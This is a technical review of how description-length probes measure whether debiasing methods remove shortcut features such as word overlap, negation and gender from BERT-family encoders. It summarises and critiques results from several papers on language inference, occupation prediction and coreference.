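Raw compression scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same property, probing dataset, class balance, block ends, type of probe, training procedure and units. Few pairs of papers meet all these conditions, so a compression of 4 in one paper and 3 in another is not evidence that the first model encodes a shortcut more clearly.

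Readers can more safely compare the direction of a difference measured within each paper, such as whether debiasing raised or lowered compression relative to the same fine-tuned model. Taking the ratio of two scores from one paper also removes any constant unit error. For instance, the overlap scores of 4.9 and 3.2 imply a code about 35% shorter for the debiased model in either unit. The ratio still depends on the amount of data and on the probe. If a paper publishes the codelength of every block, with its unit, readers can recompute compression at other dataset sizes.

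### Bayesian evidence

The evidence that Immer and colleagues use to choose a probe is also a codelength, and it needs no blocks. With a prior distribution over the weights $\theta$ of a probe family $P$, the evidence is

$$p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, P) = \int p(\theta \mid P) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\, d\theta = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, x_{1:i}, P)$$

The second form is an online code that sends one label at a time. It predicts each label by averaging over all possible probe weights, in proportion to how well they fit the labels already sent, instead of using one trained probe. The codelength in bits is $-\log_2$ of the evidence.

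For example, suppose a family contains two probes with equal prior probability. One gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, and the other always gives 0.5. Ten labels would take 1.5 bits if Bob knew which probe was better. The evidence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^{10} + 0.5^{10}) = 0.175$, or 2.5 bits. The extra bit is needed to identify the better probe, so larger families need more extra bits unless many of their probes predict well.

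Unlike the online code, exact evidence does not depend on the order of the examples. It also averages over weights, which protects it from the confident wrong predictions that a single overfitted probe makes when trained on only the first few examples. Researchers can also use evidence to choose a probe's number of layers and weight decay without held-out data.

Immer and colleagues report that random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. Their random representations were noise drawn separately for each example and contained no information about the input. An encoder with random weights, however, preserves much of its input, so this result does not show that such an encoder would always have lower evidence than a trained one.

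The main difficulty is that the integral has no exact solution for ordinary probes, so researchers must approximate it, and the approximation error may differ between encoders. They also have to choose a prior. The computation can involve fewer training runs than the online code because researchers fit each candidate architecture once to the full data instead of training a new probe for every block.

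When the best probe is chosen separately for each encoder, one encoder may get a linear probe and another a neural network. The comparison then no longer shows how easily a new linear output layer could use the shortcut. To measure this, researchers can use only linear probes and use the evidence to choose only the weight decay.

### Excess description length

Surplus description length requires a target loss, and in its original form that target is the lowest loss achievable, which is rarely known. Excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses the final model's held-out loss instead:

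$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - n\, L_{\text{test}}$$

The measure comes from research on fine-tuning, where researchers use it to estimate how much generalisable information a model has learned from its training labels. It never exceeds the surplus description length relative to the lowest achievable loss, and the two are equal if the final model reaches that loss.

Excess description length takes little compute because it needs only one training run. During the first pass through the data, Donoway and colleagues record the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it. They then sum these losses and subtract the final test loss multiplied by the number of examples. A researcher who has already computed an online code needs only the test loss of a final probe.

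For probes, the measure can mislead if reported alone. In the example with C and D, it is 90 bits for C ($5{,}210 - 12{,}800 \times 0.40$) and 1,365 bits for D ($2{,}645 - 12{,}800 \times 0.10$). C's value is lower because the probe had less to learn from it. Random labels would also give a low value, about zero on average, because a probe can learn nothing from them that applies to new examples. A low value can therefore mean either that the shortcut is very easy to read or that the probe cannot read it at all, and only the final loss shows which.

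A small test set can also make the measure unreliable, because the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by $n$. For overlap, Mendelson and Belinkov have only 464 test pairs and 18,542 training pairs, so an error of 0.02 bits per label would shift the result by 371 bits. The value can even be negative, by chance or because continued training has made the probe worse on new data.

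## What happened to shortcut features in debiased language-inference models

In most published tests, debiasing improved a language-inference model's predictions but also made the shortcut easier to extract from its representations. Mendelson and Belinkov reported this for BERT in 2021, and later papers found the same for most of the methods they tested. A few methods have improved predictions without making the shortcut easier to extract.

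### Mendelson and Belinkov's experiment

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, with ordinary training and with three debiasing objectives (product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization). They also varied the bias-only model. Some versions used hand-picked inputs, such as overlap features or the hypothesis alone. Others were BERT trained on a small sample (2,000 pairs for MNLI) or TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million weights compared with BERT's 110 million. They either trained the bias-only model first and froze it, or trained it jointly with the main model. Some combinations did not converge, so each comparison covers six to eight debiased models.

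The table gives their results for word overlap on MNLI with a linear probe, averaged over five random seeds. The HANS column covers only the pairs that share words but are not entailed, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Training | Bias-only model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | | 1.4 | 59.7% | |
| Pretraining only | | 1.9 | 77.4% | |
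| Ordinary fine-tuning | | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, frozen | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts | Overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss | Overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | Small-sample BERT, frozen | 4.1 | 92.2% | 57.1% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, joint | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| Confidence regularization | Small-sample BERT, frozen | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
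| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT, frozen | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT, joint | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

All eight debiased models were more accurate on HANS and had higher compression than the ordinary model. Even the smallest rise in compression, from 3.2 to 3.6, is about two and a half standard errors. The HANS baseline is much less certain, because the ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 18.8 points between seeds.

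### How much of the rise comes from fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning alone made overlap much easier to extract. It raised probe accuracy by 11.4 points over the pretrained model, and accuracy was only 4.2 points higher still in the debiased model where overlap was most extractable. Ordinary fine-tuning also accounts for about two thirds of the reduction in codelength between the pretrained model and that debiased model.

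The split looks different in the compression scores, which rise by 1.3 with fine-tuning and by another 1.7 with debiasing. This is because compression is a ratio, so saving the same number of bits raises it more when the code is already short. The average debiased model has a compression of 4.3, which is 1.1 higher than the fine-tuned model's.

The next table has the compression scores for all seven combinations of shortcut and dataset. It also gives the correlation, across the debiased models, between compression and the gain in out-of-distribution accuracy.

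| Shortcut | Dataset | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Debiased | Debiased models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | SNLI | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41–5.24 | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negation | MNLI | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60–2.85 | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negation | FEVER | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00–3.31 | 7 | 0.289 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1–5.8 | 7 | 0.752 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 8 | 0.358 |
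| Subsequence | SNLI | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4–6.7 | 7 | 0.672 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9–4.7 | 8 | 0.626 |

In every row, fine-tuning accounts for 66% to 89% of the drop in code length from the pretrained model to the debiased model whose shortcut feature is easiest to extract. A high compression score in a debiased model therefore comes mainly from training on the flawed dataset. Debiasing raises the score further, substantially for overlap on MNLI but very little for negation on FEVER.

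### Whether stronger debiasing makes the shortcut more extractable

Mendelson and Belinkov also make a stronger claim, that the more successfully a method debiases the predictions, the more accessible the shortcut becomes. Their main evidence is seven correlations, six of them positive. With so few models, a correlation must reach 0.81 for six models, 0.75 for seven or 0.71 for eight to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the seven does, although overlap on SNLI comes very close. For overlap on MNLI, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.85. The models are also not independent, since many share an objective or a bias-only model.

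The only negative correlation is for negation on MNLI. Debiasing hardly improved accuracy there on a hard subset of MNLI, which was 76.7% for the ordinary model and between 75.6% and 77.8% for the debiased ones. Compression still rose, so the shortcut can become easier to extract even when the predictions do not improve.

On SNLI, two debiasing methods lowered compression instead of raising it. Confidence regularization lowered overlap compression from 4.6 to 4.2 and raised HANS accuracy from 48.4% to 62.0%. Debiased focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT lowered overlap compression to 4.1 and raised HANS accuracy to 55.7%. Both also lowered subsequence compression from 5.4 to about 4.5. These two models improved on HANS less than most of the others, and they account for much of the positive correlation for overlap on SNLI. Without them, the correlation calculated from the rounded scores falls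 from about 0.75 to about 0.24.

A better-controlled test varies the strength of debiasing within one method. Mendelson and Belinkov trained models on MNLI with debiased focal loss, setting the focusing parameter $\gamma$ to 1, 2, 3 or 4. A higher $\gamma$ gives less weight to the examples that the bias-only model gets right. Compression for overlap and subsequence rose as $\gamma$ increased, which is good evidence that the loss causes the rise, at least for that method and bias-only model. But other factors also matter, because the model in the overlap table with the most extractable feature used a $\gamma$ of 1.

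Mendelson and Belinkov also tested whether debiasing makes every property easier to extract, not just shortcut features. They probed the MNLI models for nine general linguistic properties from SentEval, a standard set of probing tasks, including the tense of the main verb, the number of the subject and the depth of the parse tree. For eight of the nine, the debiased models' average compression was between 1% and 7% higher than the ordinary model's, mostly within the variation between seeds. The ninth, sentence length, varied too much between seeds to interpret. Average compression for overlap rose by about 34%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered compression for the linguistic properties while raising it for overlap. The increase is therefore largely specific to the shortcut features.

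Across the seven combinations, compression was higher for the debiased model than for the ordinary one in 46 of 50 comparisons. Several comparisons often used the same encoder, so these are not 50 separate experiments, and four of the seven increases on FEVER are smaller than the ordinary model's standard deviation. The results are still strong evidence that these methods do not remove the shortcut from BERT, and good evidence that they usually make it more extractable. The evidence that better predictions go with greater extractability is weak.

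### Repetitions with other methods and encoders

Other groups have since measured overlap compression on MNLI. Lyu and colleagues used BERT with TinyBERT as the bias-only model. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) used RoBERTa-large. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared nine earlier debiasing methods on BERT.

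| Source | Encoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelson and Belinkov | BERT | 3.2 | 3.6–4.2 | 4.6 |
| Lyu and colleagues | BERT | 3.29 | 3.68 | 4.34 |
| Joshi and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 3.5 | 4.2 | |
| Korakakis and colleagues | BERT | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The results point in the same direction in all four papers. The replications use the original probing procedure, so they do not test the measure, and any unit error in the original may have carried over.

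The 2025 comparison does not support a link between better predictions and greater extractability. Eight of the nine earlier methods it tested raised overlap compression, but the size of the increase had little relation to accuracy on the full HANS test set. Confidence regularization reached 71.9% accuracy with a compression of 4.5. Group-DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group of examples the model handles worst, reached 72.5% with a compression of 3.1. Across these nine methods and the paper's own, the correlation between compression and HANS accuracy is about −0.5, which is too weak to rule out chance with only ten models.

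One of the nine methods retrains only the output layer, so it should leave the encoder unchanged. Its compression was 3.0, against 2.9 for the ordinary model, which suggests that differences of about 0.1 are noise. In the paper's probing results, product of experts and JTT have identical values for all three shortcuts, which may be a copying error.

### Why debiasing might make a shortcut more extractable

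One explanation is that a model has to detect a shortcut to correct for it. Clark and colleagues' token experiment produced such a case, and McCoy and colleagues' counts for MNLI (2,158 overlapping pairs labelled entailment, 261 with another label) suggest how it could happen with overlap. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the bias-only model always gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and each other label 0.05. Debiased focal loss then gives the following share of the overlapping pairs' total weight to those that are not entailment:

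| Focusing parameter | Weight per entailment pair | Weight per other pair | Share of weight on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 1 | 11% |
| γ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 53% |
| γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 92% |
| γ = 4 | 0.0001 | 0.81 | 99.9% |

At $\gamma = 2$, overlap predicts "not entailment" in the weighted data about as strongly as it predicted entailment in the original data. Representing overlap then helps the encoder lower its training loss by using overlap as evidence against entailment, and this benefit grows with $\gamma$. This would fit the rise in compression with $\gamma$, but it remains a conjecture because real bias-only models do not give every overlapping pair the same probabilities.

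Lyu and colleagues instead propose that the methods change the probability of each label given the shortcut but leave the feature in the representation. This agrees with the loss formulas, which do not constrain the encoder. However, leaving the feature in place would keep compression about the same, and in their own experiment confidence regularization raised it from 3.29 to 4.34. They also argue that adjusting label probabilities lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. Product of experts did lose 2.5 points on MNLI, but confidence regularization lost almost nothing, and its shortcut was the most extractable of all.

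Joshi and colleagues argue that overlap and negation are legitimate inputs to the task, so a good model should encode them. They distinguish a feature's probability of necessity, the chance that changing the feature would change the correct label, from its probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label associated with the feature. Negation is necessary but not sufficient in this sense, because removing "not" from a contradictory hypothesis usually changes the correct label, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably create a contradiction. From samples of only 20 examples, they estimate the probability of necessity at 0.8 for negation and 0.7 for overlap.

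For comparison, they created a shortcut with a probability of necessity of zero by editing MNLI so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!". Of those pairs, 90% were neutral. They measured the compression of both shortcuts after different kinds of training, including subsampling, which drops training examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

| Training | Compression, overlap | Compression, "!!" |
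|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Subsampling made "!!" much harder to extract but left overlap as easy to extract as before, as expected if the task itself requires overlap. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed the change, since it stayed at 97.7% or higher for "!!" under every method.

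The same pattern appeared in a synthetic task, where Joshi and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on sequences of ten numbers. In one version, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers were equal, so the presence of a 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label. When they weakened the correlation between the presence of a 2 and the label in the training data, this feature became harder to extract in the first version but stayed easy to extract in the second.

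A shortcut feature's legitimate use in the task helps explain why it survives debiasing, but is a weaker explanation for why compression rises. It also does not explain why "!!" stayed so extractable after product of experts and debiased focal loss, because "!!" has no use in the task. For those two methods, the result favours either Lyu and colleagues' account or the idea that the model must detect the shortcut to correct for it.

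The "!!" experiment cannot decide between those two, because compression was already close to its limit (50, if the first block was 2% of the data), so a further rise would have been nearly invisible. A fainter irrelevant shortcut, with a compression of perhaps 3 after ordinary training, would leave room for one. Researchers could then train models with increasing values of $\gamma$:

- If the model must detect the shortcut to correct for it, compression should rise once the weighted data reverse the correlation.
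- If the methods leave the feature alone, compression should stay roughly constant.
- If only legitimate use keeps a feature in the representation, compression should fall as soon as the shortcut stops helping to predict the label.

A second test would remove the shortcut from a debiased model's representation and run the unchanged output layer on the result. The predictions should change if the model uses the shortcut to correct them, and stay the same if the output layer doesn't use it. This test would also work best with a shortcut that is irrelevant to the task, because removing overlap may hurt task performance. When Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions from which a linear classifier could read overlap, accuracy eventually dropped sharply on overlapping pairs that are not entailed, even with a newly trained classifier. Removing "!!" in the same way had little effect.

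Each of the three explanations may hold for different methods and features. It also matters whether the feature should be removed at all. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to break the correlation between a feature and the label while keeping the feature. That goal is more sensible than complete removal for overlap, which the task requires.

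### Methods that improved predictions without raising extractability

Debiasing contrastive learning, the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, adds a term to the loss that acts directly on the representation. A TinyBERT trained on the full dataset serves as the bias-only model. From the training data, the method selects examples that this model gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.6, since a shortcut has probably misled it there. For each training example, it then chooses two kinds of partner:

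- Positive partners have the same label and come from the selected examples. The method takes the 150 that are least similar to the training example.
- The negative partner has a different label but looks most similar to the bias-only model, which the method consults again for each epoch.

The loss rewards the encoder for moving an example's vector towards its positive partners and away from its negative partner:

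$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{CE}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{DCT}}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $L_{\text{DCT}}$ is the contrastive term. For an entailed pair with full overlap, a positive partner could be an entailed pair whose sentences share few words, and the negative partner could be the lawyer and judge pair, which overlaps fully but is not entailed. Representing overlap strongly would work against the contrastive term, because it would move the example away from the positive partner and closer to the negative one.

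The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning of BERT. The out-of-distribution tests are HANS for MNLI, a set of pairs with scrambled word order for SNLI, and the first version of FEVER-Symmetric for FEVER.

| Dataset and shortcut | Compression, ordinary | Compression, contrastive | Out-of-distribution accuracy, ordinary | Out-of-distribution accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
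| MNLI, overlap | 3.29 | 2.79 | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| SNLI, overlap | 4.39 | 3.14 | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| FEVER, negation | 2.57 | 2.21 | 56.5% | 63.3% |

Compression for subsequence and negation also fell on both MNLI and SNLI, and accuracy on ordinary test data did not fall. The differences in compression are several times the standard deviations. These results are clear evidence that a model can predict better without making the shortcut more extractable, even when the shortcut is overlap.

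The method reduces the shortcut without removing it. A probe still detects overlap on MNLI with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the ordinary model and 77.4% for Mendelson and Belinkov's pretrained BERT without fine-tuning. Some of that 85.4% may come from the task label rather than from overlap itself. The HANS accuracy here also combines entailed and non-entailed examples, so it does not show how well the model does on the non-entailed half. Lyu and colleagues do not report probes for other linguistic properties, so it is unclear whether the contrastive term weakens shortcuts in particular or surface information in general.

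InterpoLL, a 2025 method by Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, also changes the representations during training. It mixes the vector of an example that a small bias-only model gets right with the vector of a same-label example that this model gets wrong. The second vector contributes at most half of the mixture. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 75.6%. Overlap compression was 2.7, against 2.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. Overlap was therefore about as extractable as after ordinary fine-tuning, and the difference is too small to support the paper's description of it as a reduction.

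A third method changes which examples annotators label. *ALVIN* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2024) is a method for active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training data. ALVIN first uses the model's errors during training to separate typical examples of a class from unusual ones. It then computes points between the vectors of typical and unusual examples with the same label, finds the unlabelled examples nearest to those points, and sends annotators the ones the model is least certain about.

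After ten rounds of selecting and labelling examples from a language-inference dataset, the BERT model trained on ALVIN's selection had an overlap compression of 2.4, while models trained on the selections of six other methods, including random choice, scored between 3.1 and 3.8. In the accuracy tests, with 10% of the dataset labelled, ALVIN's model scored 42.9% on ANLI, a harder inference dataset, and the others scored between 37.0% and 40.1%.

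This supports the view that both quantities can improve together, but less strongly than the contrastive results do. The probing comparison includes no model trained on the full dataset, so it shows only that ALVIN's selection made the shortcut less extractable than other selections of the same size did. The closest substitute for ordinary fine-tuning is the model trained on randomly chosen data, which has a compression of 3.6. Each result is based on three seeds, and the standard deviation for ALVIN is 0.5. The accuracies on ANLI are also low, given that guessing among its three labels scores about 33%.

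### Larger decoder models

BERT and RoBERTa are encoder models, which represent a whole text at once, while most current language models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the compression test on debiased versions of a large decoder model. The InterpoLL paper applied its method to decoders as large as GPT-2 Large, which has about 750 million weights, and to the 3-billion-weight T5, an encoder-decoder model. Accuracy on HANS improved in both, but the paper probed only BERT.

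The shortcut persists. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.7% on MNLI in a prompt-based setting. On HANS, it scored 98.9% when the correct label was entailment and 42.3% when it was not.

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, the closest study of debiasing in decoders, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on four datasets, including MNLI and FEVER. They then split the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix into components and kept only the largest, without any retraining. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, this removed 23% to 68% of the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that do not, and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

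Sun and Troitskii suggest that the discarded components carried the shortcut, but they measured only the models' answers and left direct probing to future work. Discarding most of the change from fine-tuning also moves the model back towards its earlier state. If fine-tuning makes shortcuts more extractable in decoders, as it does in BERT, their method should lower compression, whereas debiased focal loss usually raised it. Probing the models before and after discarding the components would test this.

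A test of whether a debiased model still encodes a shortcut feature would need to cover several layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that errors caused by word overlap peak in the middle layers, where linear probes are worst at identifying individual words. A low probe score for word identity in those layers therefore does not mean that shared words have stopped affecting the representation.

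## Retraining the output layer to see whether the shortcut returns

Besides probing a debiased encoder, researchers can test whether biased predictions return when they freeze the encoder and train a new output layer on the original biased data. Orgad and colleagues call debiasing superficial if it improves the predictions but the encoder keeps the information a new output layer needs to make biased predictions again.

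### The procedure

1. Measure the bias in the debiased model's predictions.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the output layer.
3. Train a new output layer on the original data, with the original task labels.
4. Measure the bias again on the same test data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a model that had no debiasing.

The last step is a control, since retraining alone can change the bias a little. It also gives a natural scale for the result. If $B$ is any measure of bias, the share that returns is

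$$\frac{B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}}{B_{\text{ordinary}} - B_{\text{before}}}$$

where $B_{\text{before}}$ and $B_{\text{after}}$ belong to the debiased model and $B_{\text{ordinary}}$ to the ordinary model with its own new output layer. A share of 1 means that the debiased encoder gives no more protection than the ordinary one.

If debiasing only stopped the old output layer from using the shortcut, a new output layer trained on data where the shortcut predicts the label will use the shortcut too, because that lowers the loss.

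### Occupation prediction

Orgad and colleagues ran this test on RoBERTa models that read a short biography and predict the person's occupation. The dataset, Bias in Bios, covers 28 occupations, and gender is a shortcut because men and women are spread unevenly across them. For example, only 15% of the software engineers are women.

They debiased the training data in three ways. Subsampling drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men. Oversampling reaches the same balance by repeating biographies of the rarer gender. Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mrs".

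Orgad and colleagues' main measure of bias uses the true-positive-rate gap, which is the share of an occupation's women whom the model classifies correctly minus the share of its men. They correlated these gaps with the percentage of women in each occupation, so a high value means that the model tends to classify women better, relative to men, in occupations where women are more common. They also added up the absolute gaps to measure their overall size. The table gives both measures, averaged over ten fine-tuned models per row and ten new output layers per model.

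| Training data | Compression of gender | Gap correlation, before | Gap correlation, after | Sum of gaps, before | Sum of gaps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Retraining the output layer erased 84% of subsampling's improvement in the gap correlation and 64% of its improvement in the sum of gaps. Before retraining, subsampling had looked like the best method, cutting the gap correlation by more than half. Its compression of 3.57 was already a sign that the bias might return, because it was only slightly below the ordinary model's 4.12 and both values varied by more than 1 between seeds.

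The scrubbed model changed least, partly because scrubbing had removed little of the gap correlation to begin with. After retraining, the scrubbed and subsampled models were level on that measure, but the sum of gaps favours scrubbing more clearly. A probe could still identify gender with 68.8% accuracy after scrubbing, compared with 90.7% on the unscrubbed data. Orgad and colleagues found that "husband", which scrubbing was supposed to delete, was one of the strongest remaining indicators of gender.

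In a second experiment, Orgad and colleagues left a pretrained RoBERTa encoder unchanged and trained only a linear output layer. Training on subsampled data instead of the original data reduced the gap correlation from 0.84 to 0.16 and the sum of gaps from 3.09 to 1.62, while accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. The encoder was identical in both cases, with a compression of 10.12, so all the debiasing happened in the output layer. Scrubbing had almost no effect in this setting (gap correlation 0.81, sum of gaps 3.15), which suggests that it works mainly by changing the encoder.

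### How well compression predicts the return

Across the fine-tuned models, compression explained 4.9% of the variance in the sum of true-positive-rate gaps, a measure of bias in the predictions, before retraining ($R^2$ = 0.049) and 44.9% after. The $R^2$ rose for eight of the nine bias measures that Orgad and colleagues used on this task. They found the same trend with DeBERTa, a related encoder, but the relation was weaker, with $R^2$ for the sum of gaps rising from 0.000 to 0.200.

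The exception is the sum of false-positive-rate gaps, which compare how often the model wrongly assigns an occupation to women and to men. Its $R^2$ fell from 0.353 to 0.046. On this measure, the subsampled model went from least to most biased, while the oversampled model, which had by far the highest compression, ended up less biased than the ordinary one.

These figures rest on only four kinds of training data, so the number of models makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, the four rank in the same order by compression (1.70, 3.57, 4.12 and 8.52) as by the sum of gaps after retraining (1.99, 2.16, 2.48 and 2.59). The pretrained encoder with an output layer trained on the original data extends the pattern, with a compression of 10.12 and a sum of 3.09. Two rankings of five items would match by chance once in 120 times. The comparison with the pretrained encoder is looser than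 the rest because its output layer trained for 300 epochs instead of 10.

### Coreference resolution

Orgad and colleagues tested their coreference models on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", in which the pronoun either fits the stereotype of the profession or goes against it. They measured bias as the difference in F1, a combined score for precision and recall, between the two kinds of sentence.

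| Training data | Compression of gender | F1 difference, before | F1 difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Both | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

Here most of the reduction in bias remained after retraining. Retraining reversed about 36% of it for the model trained with counterfactual augmentation (adding copies of the examples with the genders swapped) and 12% for the model that combined this with removing names. These two models also had the lowest compression. Removing names alone did not reduce bias before retraining, and afterwards that model was more biased than the ordinary one.

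Compression already correlated with bias on this task before retraining, with an $R^2$ of 0.821 for the F1 difference, which fell to 0.709 afterwards. That makes sense if debiasing had changed the encoder and the output layer together. When debiasing is superficial, the original output layer hides the state of the encoder, and replacing that layer reveals the correlation between compression and bias.

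### What the random encoder does to the measure

On the biographies, a RoBERTa with random weights has a compression of 5.61 for gender, higher than the ordinary fine-tuned model's 4.12. Since an untrained network has learned no gender bias, compression cannot be a simple measure of how much of it a model has learned.

This is probably because biographies are full of words like "he" and "she", which an untrained network can preserve. On the coreference task, where masked pronouns and unfamiliar professions left few such clues, compression was 0.83 for the random encoder and 0.96 for the pretrained one, so neither did better than uniform guessing.

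The ordinary model's lower compression on the biographies therefore doesn't mean that it is less biased than an untrained one. It is safer to compare encoders that started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same task, and most of the encoders in the ranking above fit that description.

Orgad and colleagues report no predictions from an output layer trained on the random encoder, which would be a useful control. If compression alone determined how much bias an output layer can learn, the random encoder's sum of gaps should fall between those of the ordinary and oversampled models. It probably would not, because an output layer also needs features that distinguish the occupations.

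The absolute compression values are also uncertain because Orgad and colleagues used Mendelson and Belinkov's probing code, and the suspected unit error may affect their results too. If it does, the correct compression after counterfactual augmentation would be about 1.04 rather than 1.50, meaning the model retained almost no extractable information about the stereotyped gender of an unfamiliar profession.

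### What a returning bias shows

If the bias returns, the encoder contains enough information for an ordinary output layer to relearn it from the original data. This matters to anyone who plans to reuse the encoder. For example, a company might keep the encoder from a debiased occupation model and train it for a new task on unbalanced data, expecting the earlier debiasing to carry over.

Even if the shortcut returns when the output layer is retrained, the deployed model may not be using it. In the experiment with the frozen pretrained encoder, gender was easier to extract than in any fine-tuned model, yet the output layer trained on subsampled data had the lowest gap correlation of all. Someone who deploys that model unchanged gets much less biased predictions. Orgad and colleagues therefore do not dismiss such debiasing methods, but they advise care in adopting models that others have debiased.

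The test also doesn't identify which feature caused the bias to return. Women and men in the same occupation often have differently written biographies, and a new output layer could rely on the wording, or on a speciality within the occupation, without separating men from women in general. To attribute the returning bias to gender itself, researchers would have to intervene on the gender information in the representation and see whether the new layer's predictions change.

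### Why gender and word overlap gave different results

Debiasing usually made overlap and negation easier to extract from language-inference models, but it made gender easier to extract in some cases and harder in others. Orgad and colleagues point out that they studied a social bias rather than an accidental pattern in a dataset, and leave the explanation to future work. Several other differences between the studies could matter more.

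One difference is how much the pretrained encoder already exposes the feature. A biography states the person's gender in its words, so the encoder exposes it before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning for occupation reduced compression from 10.12 to 4.12. In language inference, overlap is a relation between two sentences that the encoder has to compute, and fine-tuning made it more extractable. Fine-tuning on coreference also raised the compression of a profession's stereotyped gender, from 0.96 to 1.98. In that task, knowing that most nurses are women helps a model decide whom "she" refers to. So whether fine-tuning makes a feature easier or harder to extract depends on the task as well as the feature.

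The debiasing methods differ as well. Scrubbing, which lowered the compression of gender most, is impractical for overlap. Oversampling doubled the compression of gender. It resembles debiased focal loss, since repeating biographies of female software engineers gives more weight to examples that contradict the shortcut. Subsampling hardly changed the compression of gender, and Joshi and colleagues found the same for overlap. The two sets of results look fairly consistent when grouped by method. Extra weight on the exceptions tends to make a shortcut more extractable, and dropping examples hardly changes how extractable it is. This is a conjecture from a few cases. Applying the same methods to both kinds of shortcut, with the same encoder, would test it.

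### Gender in each layer

Orgad and colleagues probed one vector per example. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured the compression of gender at every layer of several encoders, using the same biographies, and compared each layer with the same layer of a model with random weights. (Despite their inverted formula, higher values below mean more extractable.)

In the pretrained encoders, gender became less extractable through the middle layers, until near the end the random model had clearly higher compression than the trained one. Compression then rose steeply and peaked in the final layer, which usually feeds the output layer.

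They next tested four methods for reducing bias in pretrained models. The clearest result came from applying counterfactual data augmentation to BERT-large, either from the start of pretraining or after it was complete. StereoSet and DiFair are tests of bias in a model's outputs, and 100 is the ideal score on both.

| BERT-large | Compression, final layer | StereoSet | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
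| Augmentation from the start | 11.98 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
| Augmentation afterwards | 20.34 | 69.14 | 84.56 |

The two augmented models score nearly the same on these output tests but have very different representations. Their scores did differ on a third test, CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50. The model augmented from the start scored 53.82 and the other scored 56.87.

Training with more dropout (randomly switching off activations) from the start also lowered final-layer compression in BERT-large, though by less. When the extra dropout was applied afterwards to the smaller BERT-base, all three output scores improved, but compression rose from 23.47 to 24.63. That rise is only 5%, and compression varied far more between seeds in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, so it is better evidence that dropout failed to reduce the gender information than that it added any. The other two methods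 were small modules added to the model and trained on augmented text, and a projection meant to remove gender from the representations. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar judged the results for the modules mixed and the projection ineffective.

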